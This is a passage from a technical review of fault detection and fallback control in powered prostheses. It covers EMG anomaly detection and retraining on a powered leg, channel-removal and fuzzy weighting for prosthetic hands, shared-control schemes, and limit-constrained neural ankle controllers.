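The Petri net alone did at least as well as the full design on both measures, so the safety result doesn't justify adding the fuzzy and learned parts. Elbazzazi and colleagues argue that these parts can adapt to noisy commands and different users, but that claim would need a test with real people. The safety score also counts a stop as a success. In two of the ten sample episodes they list, the network correctly recognised a left turn but the Petri net stopped the chair.

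The evidence for prostheses is even thinner. Limited searches of arXiv and PubMed found no study that tested a fuzzy supervisor over a learned prosthesis controller during sensor dropout. The closest match is an above-elbow prosthesis, described in the review *Emerging Frontiers in Robotic Upper-Limb Prostheses*, that combines an EMG classifier with fuzzy control. Its fuzzy logic helps control the arm, which is a different task from checking whether the classifier's signals are still reliable.

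## Leg prostheses that stop using unreliable muscle signals

Researchers in Chicago have built a powered prosthetic leg that checks whether its muscle signals are still reliable. The leg reads electrodes on the thigh and mechanical sensors in the prosthesis. When the muscle signals look abnormal, it ignores them and uses only the mechanical sensors. The supervised part is a learned classifier, fitted to recorded steps, that predicts what the user is about to do. Conventional rules then control the joints.

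### How the leg chooses an activity

The leg has separate modes for activities such as standing, walking on level ground, walking down a ramp and climbing stairs. Within each mode, a finite-state machine divides the step into states, and in each state the joint behaves like a spring with a damper:

torque = −*k*(*θ* − *θ*₀) − *b* × (joint speed)

Here *θ* is the joint angle, *k* the stiffness, *θ*₀ the spring's rest angle and *b* the damping. The choice of mode sets *k*, *θ*₀ and *b* for the whole step, so a wrong choice can make the knee yield when the user expects support.

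In the powered leg described by Spanias (2016) in *An Adaptive Pattern Recognition Algorithm for a Powered Lower Limb Prosthesis*, the software takes 300 milliseconds of data at events such as heel contact and toe-off and reduces each signal to a few features, such as its average or how often it crosses zero. A classifier then picks the mode that best matches these features. Because leg muscles behave differently at different points of the step, Huang, Kuiken and Lipschutz (2009) proposed recognising the activity separately in each gait phase in *A Strategy for Identifying Locomotion Modes Using Surface Electromyography*.

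EMG is useful here because muscles become electrically active 30 to 100 milliseconds before the limb moves. Before the mechanical sensors register movement, a change in the thigh muscles' electrical activity can show that the user is about to climb a stair.

### Which wrong predictions are dangerous

If the classifier predicts stairs at toe-off while the user is walking on level ground, the leg prepares for a stair that isn't there. If the leg switches to level walking in mid-stance while the user is descending stairs, the knee's resistance changes while it carries the user's weight. Spanias classes both errors as substantial, meaning they would greatly affect stability and an experimenter would have to correct them. Mistaking level ground for a downward ramp at heel contact is only a moderate error, because the user would notice it but could keep walking.

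This classification draws on an earlier experiment, cited by Spanias, in which people with above-knee amputations walked while the leg made wrong predictions. Depending on the activity and gait phase, they either did not notice the error or noticed it but still felt stable.

Spanias and his colleagues then recorded six people on level ground, ramps and stairs, and sorted the classifier's errors by their likely effect. They compared a system that changes mode exactly at heel contact or toe-off with one that waits another 90 milliseconds for more data. The classifiers in this comparison used only mechanical sensors.

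| Likely effect of the error | Errors per person, no delay | Errors per person, 90 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticeable | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 28 | 8 |
| Substantial | 6 | 2 |

There were about 3,500 predictions per person. Waiting removed roughly two thirds of the dangerous errors. Users did not notice the delay at heel contact, and the small delay they noticed at toe-off did not stop them from using the leg.

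The researchers did this sorting afterwards on recorded data, so nobody experienced these particular errors while walking. The remaining 0.06% rate of substantial errors would still mean three or four a day, assuming two predictions per step and 3,000 steps a day on the prosthesis. The everyday figure could be lower, because most people meet fewer stairs and ramps than the laboratory course had. But earlier work found that one wrong prediction made errors on the next steps more likely.

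### Detecting abnormal muscle signals

A classifier's confidence is a poor fault detector. Confidence is low when a signal lies near the border between two activities, but a broken electrode can produce a signal far from every activity the classifier was trained on. The classifier may then choose the wrong activity with high confidence.

Spanias instead measures how likely the current muscle signals are, given the training data. The software treats the training features as a multivariate normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, and calculates a log-likelihood for each new list of features *x*:

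ln *p*(*x*) = constant − ½(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)

With a single feature, the last term is half the square of the feature's distance from the mean in standard deviations. With many features, the covariance also captures how they normally vary together, so the test can flag an unusual combination of ordinary values. If the log-likelihood is more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data, the classifier leaves out all the EMG and uses only the mechanical sensors.

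Spanias tested this detector by inserting artificial faults into one randomly chosen EMG channel in recordings from eight people. The faults were zeros, to simulate a short circuit, and a large 60-hertz wave, to simulate an electrode that had lifted off the skin.

| Muscle signals | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Training data | −15 |
| New data without an inserted fault | −24 |
| One channel reading zero | −302 |
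| One channel with a 60-hertz wave | −14,000 |

The standard deviation in the training data was about 22, so the threshold was near −82 if these averages are accurate. The detector caught every inserted fault and raised few false alarms. But both faults were crude, and a small electrode shift is harder to recognise. When four people returned for a second session, the detector still accepted the EMG on about 30% of their steps.

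Switching to the mechanical sensors helped a great deal in the lifted-electrode test. Compared with a classifier that kept using the bad signal, it cut errors by 93% when the user continued the same activity and by 70% when the user changed activity. (Spanias also tried removing only the affected channels, a method covered in the section on prosthetic hands.)

Ignoring a bad electrode removed one source of error, but the fallback, a classifier using only mechanical sensors, was still a weak predictor on this early version of the leg. In the second session, it made errors on 5.8% of steps within an activity and 23% of changes between activities.

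### Retraining while the user walks

Muscle signals (EMG) change whenever the user takes the leg off and puts it back on, because the electrodes land in slightly different places. A detector with a fixed model of normal signals could permanently reject healthy EMG, so the complete system learns from the new signals.

Learning requires the right answer for each step, and the classifier's own prediction may be wrong. The software waits until the stride is over, then uses the mechanical data from the whole stride to work out which activity it was. This is easier than predicting. In a trial with six people described in the thesis, the backward-looking estimate was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the predictions. The software then moves the stored average for that activity towards the new signal:

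new average = old average + (new signal − old average) / *N*

*N* is the number of examples so far, so each update has a small effect. The software updates the covariance in a similar way and periodically rebuilds the classifier from both.

*Online adaptive neural control of a robotic lower limb prosthesis* (Spanias, Simon and colleagues, *Journal of Neural Engineering*, 2018) reports the trial of this system. Eight people with above-knee amputations first walked on level ground, ramps and stairs while an experimenter changed the leg's modes by hand. In a later session, the leg chose the modes itself. According to Physics World's *Adaptive system enhances robotic limb control*, the system used EMG in 69% of its predictions during the first quarter of that session and in 96% by the end.

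| System | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Mechanical sensors only | 4.44% |
| Mechanical sensors and EMG, no retraining | 4.38% |
| Mechanical sensors and EMG, with retraining | 4.03% |

The improvement was statistically significant but small, about one fewer error in every 250 to 300 predictions. Most of the remaining errors were probably tolerable. The most common was classifying ramp descent as level walking, which usually disturbed the user only slightly. The leg wrongly switched to stair climbing on level ground less than 1% of the time.

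Better mechanical sensing seems to have made more difference than the muscle signals. In earlier online studies that Spanias cites, adding EMG cut the error rate from 14.1% to 7.9%. The newer leg used the 90-millisecond delay, separate classifiers for different modes, and a load cell that measured force and moment in every direction. In the thesis's offline analysis of this leg, adding EMG no longer reduced errors. If an electrode comes loose, the fallback is now almost as accurate as the full system.

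Retraining carries a risk because the software also updates the detector's model of normal signals. If a loose electrode kept producing the same bad signal, the detector could gradually start treating it as normal. The classifier might learn to work around a channel that stayed dead, but an electrode that lost contact on only some steps would be harder to handle. A safer design could keep a copy of the original model and require a prosthetist's check before the updated model moves too far from it.

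### What came after the 2018 trial

The Chicago group later applied adaptation to a neural network. In *Real-Time Adaptation of an Artificial Neural Network for Transfemoral Amputees*, Woodward, Simon and colleagues (2022) started with pooled data from three people, then adapted the controller to try to shorten the training each user must complete.

Other researchers let muscle signals shape the movement directly instead of predicting activities. In *Stand-Up, Squat, Lunge, and Walk With a Robotic Knee and Ankle Prosthesis* (2021), two people performed all four movements under control shared between the user and the prosthesis. Song, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to continuous neural control of walking in *Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after amputation*.

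Losing EMG is more serious under direct control, where the muscle signal sets the movement itself. The Chicago leg can drop the muscle signals because it uses them only to help choose between modes that already work without them. A directly controlled leg needs a different controller to take over when the signal fails, which may happen in the middle of a step.

### A low-cost knee that falls back to stance

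A prototype from Kazakhstan responds much more cautiously when it loses muscle signals. *Design and Testing of an Emg-Controlled Semi-Active Knee Prosthesis* (Ozhikenov, Nurgizat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 0.87 kg knee built from parts costing less than $400. The knee combines a small motor with passive damping, and it reads one EMG channel from the front of the thigh and one motion sensor on the lower leg.

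Its controller is conventional. A finite-state machine with five states tracks the step, and the knee responds when the EMG rises more than three standard deviations above its resting level. The paper describes three responses to faults:

| Fault | Described response | Reported test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the EMG or motion signal | Hold a stance state and block swing until valid readings return | None |
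| Frozen software | Restart the processor and set motor torque to zero | None |
| Low battery voltage | Switch off the motor and rely on high passive damping | Time for the joint to settle after switching off the motor, but not a falling voltage |

A watchdog timer is a hardware countdown that the control program has to restart at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the countdown runs out and the hardware resets the processor. The program then has to work out the gait phase again before it can safely move the knee. A watchdog cannot detect a bad sensor, because a program that keeps reading a frozen value still restarts the countdown on time.

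Ozhikenov and colleagues do not explain how the knee detects a lost signal. A dead electrode could look like a relaxed muscle, as in the knee exoskeleton with fuzzy rules. A lifted electrode can instead pick up strong electrical interference, which the knee could interpret as a deliberate contraction.

The tests, done on a bench and with one able-bodied person, measured strength, power consumption, movement accuracy and response time. After the muscle became active, the knee took about 1.05 seconds to reach the commanded angle, roughly twice as long as the swing phase Shim and colleagues cite for passive prostheses. The prototype would have to be much faster before anyone could test its fallbacks at normal walking speed.

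### If the signal disappears in mid-swing

If the signal disappears during swing, a knee held in a stance state can trip the user because it may not bend enough for the foot to clear the ground. The paper gives no separate procedure for this case.

In a leg that measures 45 cm from hip to knee and 45 cm from knee to ankle, bending the knee to an angle *φ* shortens the distance from hip to ankle by 90 × (1 − cos(*φ*/2)) cm. The leg is 12 cm shorter at 60 degrees, a typical bend during swing, but only 1.4 cm shorter at 20 degrees. If the signal drops out when the knee has reached 20 degrees and the fallback stops the knee from bending further, the user loses most of the clearance and the toe will probably hit the ground.

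If the signal drops out at 60 degrees, the foot clears the ground, but if the stance state also resists straightening, the knee may still be bent at landing, as it was in the Rheo Knee's falls. The stance state is clearly the right fallback only near the end of swing, when the knee is almost straight.

A better response would depend on which signal had failed. If only the EMG disappears after swing has begun, the knee could finish the swing using the motion sensor, much as the Chicago leg continues on its mechanical sensors. If the motion sensor fails, the knee could complete the swing on a timer and then hold stance. This would be a small change because the prototype already uses a preset swing curve that depends only on time, provided the motor can still measure its own position.

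The timer would work only if the user kept walking at the same pace. Thatte, Shah and Geyer (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Lower Limb Prosthesis Stance Control*, demonstrated the problem by suddenly stopping a treadmill halfway through stance. A phase estimate based on time continued to the end of the step, while one based on joint movement stopped when the person did, and the knee and ankle settled into a standing position. A timed fallback should therefore cover no more than the rest of one swing.

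### Falls when every sensor works

Falling back to mechanical sensors works only if the leg's controller interprets their signals correctly. Thatte and colleagues tested this on uneven ground with seven able-bodied people, who wore a powered leg on an adapter and repeatedly stepped on blocks 3 cm high. They counted how often the participants needed a handrail or the safety harness to regain their balance.

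A conventional finite-state controller moved the leg from one stance state to the next when a knee or ankle angle crossed a threshold. Stepping on a block produced unusual angles, which sometimes triggered the next state too early. In late stance, the controller reduced the knee torque towards zero so that the knee could bend for swing. If this happened while the user's weight was in the wrong place, the knee collapsed. Thatte and colleagues attribute many of the near-falls to these early transitions, although the sensors measured the angles correctly.

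The alternative controller combined the angles and speeds of the hip, knee and ankle in an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts how far the step should have progressed, compares the readings expected at that point with the actual ones, and corrects its estimate. Because the estimate changes smoothly, one odd angle reading is less likely to switch the leg to a new phase. The new controller caused significantly fewer near-falls than the finite-state controller. A participant with an amputation did only the normal walking test, so the result on blocks comes entirely from able-bodied people.

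*Design and Evaluation of Robust Control Methods for Robotic Transfemoral Prostheses* (Thatte, 2019) reports the same weakness in an earlier experiment, where poor phase estimation caused many of the falls with the finite-state controller. Users also tripped during swing with both that controller and one modelled on human muscles and reflexes.

A faulty angle sensor could trigger the same premature change of state as a block. On the Chicago leg, the fault could affect more of the system, because the mechanical sensors also determine when the classifier makes its predictions, serve as the fallback for EMG, and label the steps used for retraining. A drifting sensor could corrupt all three while the EMG detector correctly detected no fault in the muscle signals.

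A leg with separate motion sensors on the thigh and lower leg could continuously check its mechanical readings against each other instead of against the Kalman filter's predictions. A block underfoot also produces readings the filter doesn't predict, so a strict limit on prediction error would reject good sensors just when the user needed them. The angles of the leg must agree whether the foot is on a block or in the air. For example, if the thigh tilts 20 degrees forward and the knee is bent 60 degrees, the lower leg must tilt 40 degrees back. A mismatch would show that one of these three readings was wrong, but not which one, so the leg would still need a fallback that relied on none of them.

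## Prosthetic hands: detecting bad signals and wrong commands

The powered leg from Chicago can work without muscle signals (EMG) because it also has mechanical sensors. Most prosthetic hands rely on EMG from the forearm alone to detect what the user wants, so discarding all of it would make the hand unresponsive. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to discard only the bad channels.

### From muscle channels to a hand movement

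Users typically control a prosthetic hand by tensing the forearm muscles that would move a natural one. Each electrode on the skin provides one channel of muscle signal. As on the Chicago leg, software reduces each short window of signal to a few features, and a learned classifier uses them to pick a movement.

Zhang and Huang (2015), in *A real-time, practical sensor fault-tolerant module for robust EMG pattern recognition*, use six channels and 160-millisecond windows, with a new window every 20 milliseconds. For each channel, their software calculates the average size of the signal, the number of times it crosses zero, the length of the waveform and the number of times its slope changes sign. Each window gives 24 features.

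Their classifier uses linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for this task. During training, the user repeats each movement while the software records the features. It stores the average feature list *μ* for each movement, and one covariance matrix *Σ* that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new feature list *f*, each movement gets a score:

score = *f*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*μ* − ½*μ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*μ*

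The classifier chooses the movement with the highest score.

A made-up hand with two channels shows what a fault does to these scores. One electrode sits over the muscles that close the hand and the other over those that open it. The only feature is the average size of the signal:

| Movement | Average from closing muscles | Average from opening muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Close | 4 | 1 |
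| Open | 1 | 4 |

If both features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, *Σ* drops out of the formula. Suppose the user tries to close the hand and the channels read 3 and 1.5. Closing scores 5.0, rest 2.0 and opening 0.5, so the hand closes. If the reading from the electrode over the closing muscles drops to zero, closing scores −7.0, rest 0.5 and opening −2.5, so the classifier chooses rest and the hand doesn't close.

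The second channel still holds useful information. If the software leaves out the dead channel and scores the movements on the remaining reading of 1.5, closing gets 1.0, rest 0.6 and opening −2.0. Closing has the highest score again, although by a much smaller margin, so the hand closes.

### What one lost channel costs

In *Assessing the Resilience of sEMG Classifiers to Sensor Malfunction and Signal Saturation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well a classifier performs after such a loss. Nine people made 13 hand and wrist gestures in one session a day for three days. They wore four sensors around the forearm and one on the biceps. The researchers compared linear discriminant analysis with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between gestures, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

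With the same features, the random forest was substantially more accurate than the other two classifiers. The support vector machine's accuracy varied widely from person to person. The researchers then disconnected each of the five channels in turn, using the random forest with its three best pairs of features. Accuracy depended on which channel was missing but always stayed above about 89%. The most stable pair combined the signal's size with the length of its waveform.

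They also clipped the signals to imitate an amplifier at its limit. Accuracy rose steadily as the clipping became milder, and approached or exceeded 95% at the mildest setting. That setting is hard to relate to a real amplifier because the paper describes scaling each channel to a standard deviation of 1 before clipping it at 0.1, which would cut off about 92% of the samples in a normally distributed signal.

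The 89% figure probably overstates performance in everyday use. Neighbouring windows shared 80% of their data, and the researchers split individual windows between the training and test sets, so many test windows had a near copy in the training set. The researchers also don't say whether they retrained the forest without the missing channel or fed it the dead signal, which can make a large difference to the result.

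A supplementary test suggests that taking the sensors off and putting them back on another day is a bigger problem than losing a channel. With all five channels working, the same feature pairs reached 92% to 93% when the training and test data came from one session, but only 61% to 63% when they came from different sessions, a drop of about 30 percentage points.

### Removing a channel in four milliseconds

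Zhang and Huang's module checks each channel separately and removes only the ones that fail. It treats the four features of channel *n* as a list *f*ₙ and calculates how far they are from the average for each movement:

distance² = (*f*ₙ − *μ*ₙ)ᵀ*Σ*ₙₙ⁻¹(*f*ₙ − *μ*ₙ)

Here *μ*ₙ and *Σ*ₙₙ are the parts of the stored averages and covariance that belong to channel *n*. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also determines the log-likelihood in the Chicago leg's detector. If the smallest distance across all the movements exceeds a threshold, the module flags the channel as abnormal. The detector needs only healthy training data, so engineers don't have to predict every kind of fault.

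The classifier expects 24 features, so it can't run on the 20 that remain when one channel is gone. An earlier version of the module solved this by recalculating the classifier from the stored training data without the bad channel. On a small 600 MHz processor this took nearly a second, during which the hand would have received about 50 decisions. Some disturbances last only a few hundred milliseconds, so the fault could end before the new classifier was ready.

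Zhang and Huang noticed that most of this calculation is unnecessary. The covariance between two features depends only on those two features, so removing a third leaves it unchanged. To drop one channel, the software deletes four entries from each average, and four rows and the matching four columns from the covariance matrix, which shrinks from 24 by 24 to 20 by 20. Inverting this smaller matrix gives the same classifier as full retraining.

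This takes less than 4 milliseconds, which fits within the 20 milliseconds between decisions. It also cuts the memory needed from about 507 kilobytes to 2.9 kilobytes, because the prosthesis no longer has to store the training data. The original classifier is still available when the disturbance ends.

The shortcut works for linear discriminant analysis because the classifier consists of averages and covariances. A random forest has no rows to delete, because its trees may use the missing channel at any branch. Engineers could instead prepare a separate forest for every set of working channels. This would take 31 forests for five channels and 63 for six.

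### How much accuracy came back

Zhang and Huang tested the module in real time on five able-bodied people and one man born without most of his left forearm. The able-bodied participants performed seven movements, including rest. The man performed five, because he could not consistently produce more.

During the test, an experimenter tapped up to three electrodes at a time. To simulate a loose contact, the software added signals from electrodes that the researchers had partly peeled off the skin beforehand. It also added random noise at three strengths. The simulated faults lasted between 100 and 400 milliseconds. For the able-bodied participants, the average accuracy was:

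| Disturbance | One channel, no module | One channel, with module | Three channels, no module | Three channels, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped electrode | 44.5% | 96.0% | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Loose contact | 66.2% | 97.4% | 35.1% | 84.2% |
| Strongest noise | 74.6% | 96.6% | 39.7% | 84.4% |
| Weakest noise | 90.1% | 96.7% | 72.1% | 87.5% |

When there was no disturbance, accuracy was about 98.9% with or without the module. Tapping one of the six electrodes made more than half the decisions wrong. With three electrodes tapped, the classifier did worse than guessing randomly among the seven movements, which would be right about 14% of the time, so the taps evidently pushed it towards particular wrong answers.

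Removing the bad channels recovered most of the loss, but at 84% accuracy about one decision in six is still wrong, or eight per second at 50 decisions per second. A supervisor would probably need a further fallback, such as keeping the hand still until more channels return.

The man with the limb difference lost accuracy faster as more channels failed, even though the detector found faults about as often as it did for the others. Zhang and Huang attribute this to less overlap between his signals. On an intact forearm, several electrodes pick up related muscle activity, so one can partly replace another, but a short residual limb offers less of this redundancy. The people who need the module most may therefore benefit least from it, although one participant is too few to establish that.

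Participants in these trials followed instructions on a screen while a laptop classified their movements, and none of them controlled a prosthetic hand. The researchers measured the retraining time separately on the small processor. The module made better decisions during short disturbances, but the trials could not measure how often a user would drop a cup, which might matter more to the user.

### Missed faults and false alarms

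A low threshold catches more faults but also removes more healthy channels. Suppose a fault shifts a single feature by three standard deviations, and the healthy feature follows a bell curve. With six channels and 50 windows per second, the detector makes 300 checks every second:

| Threshold | Faulty windows missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | About 14 per second |
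| 3 standard deviations | 50% | About 0.8 per second |
| 4 standard deviations | 84% | About 1 per minute |

No threshold gives both high sensitivity and few false alarms. A common solution is to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, but Zhang and Huang instead limited how much false alarms could reduce accuracy. Their software runs the module on the training data, treating all of it as healthy, and picks the most sensitive threshold that lowers accuracy by at most 0.2%.

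The difference matters because many false alarms do no harm. The module wrongly flagged 1% to 2.5% of healthy readings, or roughly three to seven per second across six channels. In more than 90% of these cases, the remaining channels still led to the same decision.

For the man with the limb difference, the false alarm rate was 2.1% per channel, so at most 13% of his decisions could have involved a false alarm. Of those, 1.9% went wrong as a result, which is no more than 0.24% of all his decisions and close to the allowance. False alarms improved about half as many decisions, because the module sometimes removed a channel that was already misleading the classifier.

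Missed faults were far more common. For the able-bodied participants, the detector caught 88% of the readings disturbed by tapping but only 52% of those with the weakest noise. Noise too weak to detect was usually also too weak to change the decision. With the module running, accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of disturbance.

The allowance limits the harm from false alarms only for data that resemble those from the training session. Sweat, tired muscles or a raised arm can change healthy EMG, and the module could then reject several good channels at once. The threshold might be much too strict for a hand worn all day.

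### Faults that look like healthy signals

The detector accepts a channel if its reading is normal for any movement. In the made-up hand, a reading of zero from the closing muscles is 4 units from the average for closing but only 0.5 units from the average for rest. A detector that takes the smallest distance would accept this reading, even though the zero comes from the dropout that stopped the hand from closing.

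Zhang and Huang did not test a channel that reads zero. Their other features might detect one, because electrical noise makes a healthy resting channel cross zero many times a second. But designers often set the software to ignore tiny crossings, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did, which would remove this difference. A separate check for a completely flat signal would be easy to add, and it could also catch a frozen channel, since healthy EMG never repeats itself exactly.

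A shift of all the electrodes is much harder to detect. If the user puts the socket on slightly rotated, each electrode may end up over a neighbouring muscle. In the extreme case, each of the made-up hand's two electrodes sits over the other's muscle. An attempt to close the hand then gives readings of 1 and 4. Each reading is normal for its channel, and together they exactly match the average for opening. The classifier therefore opens the hand, and a check based on distance from the training data cannot detect the error.

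Smaller shifts may produce unusual combinations of readings that are each normal on their own. The Chicago leg's detector tests all the muscle features together, so it is more likely to detect these combinations than Zhang and Huang's separate checks. But if every channel has shifted a little, there is no single bad channel to remove, and the user needs to reposition the socket or retrain the classifier. Zhang and Huang left electrode shift, fatigue and arm movement for later tests, so their results don't cover the day-to-day changes that caused a drop of about 30 percentage points in the 2026 study.

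### Replacing or discounting a bad channel

In *Virtual Sensor of Surface Electromyography in a New Extensive Fault-Tolerant Classification System*, de Moura and Balbinot (2018) estimate a faulty channel's signal from the channels that still work, instead of removing the channel. The classifier so keeps its usual number of inputs and can, in principle, continue without retraining.

The tests used recordings from ten people with amputations and ten without, with 12 channels and 17 movements plus rest. Without retraining, the estimated signal recovered between 4% and 38% of accuracy on average after simulated electrode shifts, movement disturbances and saturation. Retraining the classifier with the estimated signal included worked best, bringing accuracy to an average of 5.7% below that for clean signals, but it gives up much of the method's intended advantage. The estimate also comes entirely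 from the other channels, so it can't restore information that only the lost channel carried.

De Moura and Balbinot's detector is much slower than Zhang and Huang's. It activates the virtual sensor only when more than 70% of the last three seconds look contaminated, so it does not respond to bursts shorter than 2.1 seconds. Every simulated fault in the 2015 trial would have ended before then. The slower rule suits an electrode that has come loose permanently and should produce fewer false alarms. It can still reject too much. De Moura and Balbinot excluded one volunteer with an amputation whose recordings were so noisy that the detector found faults in almost every channel.

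Trajdos and Kurzynski (2025), in *A Compound Classification System Based on Fuzzy Relations*, keep every channel but give the doubtful ones less weight. For each channel, a detector trained on clean signals produces a purity value *r* between 0 and 1. The software then compares the new window with recorded windows and calculates how strongly each one counts:

weight = *r* × exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

Here, *d* is the distance between the two windows' features, and *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The relation is fuzzy because two windows can be partly similar, just as the conditions in MONIMAD's rules can be partly true. For each channel, the software takes the most similar recorded windows and adds up their weights by movement. It then adds each movement's totals across all channels and chooses the movement with the largest sum.

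Suppose three channels support closing with totals of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and opening with 0.5, 0.8 and 2.7. Opening has the higher sum, 4.0 to 3.3, because of the third channel. If that channel is noisy and has a purity of 0.1, its contribution shrinks to a tenth and closing has the higher sum, 3.2 to 1.6. The software doesn't have to rebuild anything when the purity changes.

Trajdos and Kurzynski added simulated noise to between one and seven of eight channels, in recordings from nine people with amputations. They ranked seven methods by balanced accuracy, which gives each movement equal importance. A rank of 7 is the best possible:

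| Signal-to-noise ratio | Plain classifier | Fuzzy weights | All-or-nothing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most noise) | 3.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 (least noise) | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The fuzzy classifier was significantly better than the plain one at ratios of 3 or lower, but significantly worse at 5 or higher. When the signals were fairly clean, it presumably lost useful information by discounting good channels. Zhang and Huang's accuracy allowance guards against this loss. Trajdos and Kurzynski instead tuned their detector to separate clean signals from artificial outliers, without checking how its errors affected the choice of movement.

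In the main design, the fuzzy method's graded weights did no better than keeping or dropping each channel outright. But they did significantly better in a simpler classifier from the same study, so partly contaminated channels can still contain useful information. Ranks also don't measure how many more movements a user would get right, since a method can rank first by a tiny margin.

### Checking the commands for instability

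Signals from a shifted socket can pass every check and still make the hand respond incorrectly, so a supervisor can also monitor the controller's output. Meattini, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Instability Detection for Interactive Myocontrol of Prosthetic Hands*, did this for a learned controller that turns EMG into four values between 0 and 1, which set the motor currents for the fingers. If a value falls below 0.3, the fingers it controls open.

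When the controller misreads the user's muscles, its output often swings back and forth across the 0.3 line. A second learned classifier decides whether a stretch of data contains a failure, based on how often each of the four values crosses this line and how often the fingers switch between bending and straightening.

Five able-bodied people and one person with a below-elbow amputation, all experienced users of the controller, picked up a mug, carried it to a place about a metre higher or lower, and released it. To make errors more likely, the researchers trained the controller on only one example of each movement, with the participant seated. They then marked every moment in the video when the hand moved against the participant's evident intention.

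The detector's balanced error rate, the mean of its miss and false alarm rates, averaged 18.9%. Counts of finger movements worked significantly better than counts of threshold crossings alone. Some crossings were too fast for the fingers to follow, so they caused no visible failure.

This accuracy is promising for a first attempt but too low for a supervisor that interrupts the user. If both error rates were 18.9% and the detector checked a new half-second window each time, it would raise a false alarm about every 2.7 seconds of normal use. The researchers intended a gentler response, in which the detector prompts the hand to collect more data and update its controller. They tested the detector only on recordings, so they did not show that it would improve control.

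The detector also responds to changes in movement, so it may miss serious failures that involve little movement. If all the muscle signals disappeared while the user was carrying a mug, the controller would probably classify this as rest. The fingers would open once and stay open, dropping the mug, but the counts would look much like those of a deliberate release.

Opening the hand is a poor fallback when the user is holding something. Keeping the last grip would be better for a mug, but it could leave the hand clamped on a hot pan or another person's fingers. As with a prosthetic knee, the right response depends on what the user is doing when the signal fails. The controller could use motor current to detect whether the hand is holding an object and, if so, keep a light grip, as long as the user has another way to release it.

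### The user as fallback

Users can see what the hand is doing and know what they wanted it to do, so they are a natural fallback, but they don't always react quickly. Meattini and colleagues gave participants a button to press whenever the hand failed. Participants sometimes pressed it seconds after the failure, and they missed some failures altogether. A user can correct a badly turned wrist before reaching for a cup, but probably can't react in time to save a cup that is already slipping.

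How easily the user can take over also depends on what the automation does in the meantime. *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses* (Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways to share control of a hand that automatically turned its wrist to suit the object. Neither the automation nor the user's control interface was learned. Motion capture and preset wrist angles guided the automation, while push buttons detected which movement the user wanted and EMG set only the speed.

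Ten able-bodied people wore the prosthesis on an adapter and grasped a box or a cylinder from different sides. They also had to press a button whenever they heard a beep, which measured how much attention grasping left them. In some trials, the researchers secretly added an error of 30 or 60 degrees to the automation's target.

| Scheme | What happens when the user gives a command | Median increase in task time as errors grew |
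|---|---|---|
| Sequential | All automation stops, then resumes 1.5 seconds after the last command | 3.1 s |
| Simultaneous | Automation runs only during the command and moves the other joints | 6.3 s |
| Continuous | Automation keeps moving the other joints, and takes back the user's joint after 1.5 seconds | 9.1 s |

When the automation made no errors, all three schemes were faster than manual control. With 60-degree errors, all three were slower. The sequential scheme performed best with these errors because a single command switched off the automation completely, leaving the user with an ordinary manual prosthesis. Users then reacted to the beeps about as quickly as with manual control.

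In the other schemes, the user and the automation could work against each other. For example, a participant using the simultaneous scheme would correct one wrist joint, then start to correct another. The second command reactivated the automation, which moved the first joint back to the wrong angle. Some participants had to repeat their corrections until the hand happened to reach a usable position.

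The same problem could occur in the sequential scheme if the user paused for more than 1.5 seconds. A longer delay would help, but it would withhold useful assistance after a small adjustment. It might be better to keep the automation off until the user finishes the grasp, since even one correction suggests that the automation's target for this object is wrong.

The push buttons made the user's commands almost perfectly reliable. On a real prosthesis, those commands would normally come from the same electrodes that the classifier uses. A loose electrode could then cause a wrong movement and block the user's attempt to correct it, a common-cause failure. A small switch pressed with the other hand would avoid this, though it would be awkward for someone carrying a tray with both hands.

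## A learned ankle controller with limits on its commands

A supervisor can also limit how far and how fast a joint may move, without checking the quality of the signals behind a command. In 2023, researchers applied such limits to a neural network that controls a powered prosthetic ankle. By contrast, many of the controllers that the fuzzy and Simplex supervisors monitor are not learned.

### Learning the ankle angle from recorded walking

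For *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), Majd, Clark and colleagues recorded a healthy person walking without a prosthesis. Motion sensors on the thigh, lower leg and foot took 100 readings per second. The researchers calculated the ankle angle from the lower-leg and foot sensors, then used imitation learning to train a small network to reproduce that angle from the thigh and lower-leg sensors alone. On the prosthesis, the network reads about the last ten samples and outputs an ankle angle, and a conventional controller drives the motor to that angle.

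This training does not prevent the network from outputting an extreme angle when its input is unfamiliar, so the researchers set two limits for the walking tests. The commanded angle had to stay between −14 and 24 degrees, since a larger movement could upset the user's balance or push the ankle into its mechanical stops. The commanded angle could also change by at most 2 degrees per time step.

The paper gives the second limit in degrees per second, but its formula compares consecutive commands, which suggests the unit should be degrees per time step. At 2 degrees per second, the ankle would take 19 seconds to cross its range, which is far too slow for walking. At 100 commands per second, a limit of 2 degrees per time step allows 200 degrees per second.

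### How the repair works

Majd and colleagues build the limits into the network by repairing it after training. They choose one layer, keep the weights in all the others fixed, and let an optimiser search for new weights in the chosen layer. It minimises

Σ (output − recorded angle)² + *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest change to any weight. The repaired network therefore stays close to both the recorded walking and the original weights. The limits are hard conditions, so the optimiser rejects any solution that breaks one of them on any of the repair samples. There were 150 of these samples, including some on which the original network had broken a limit.

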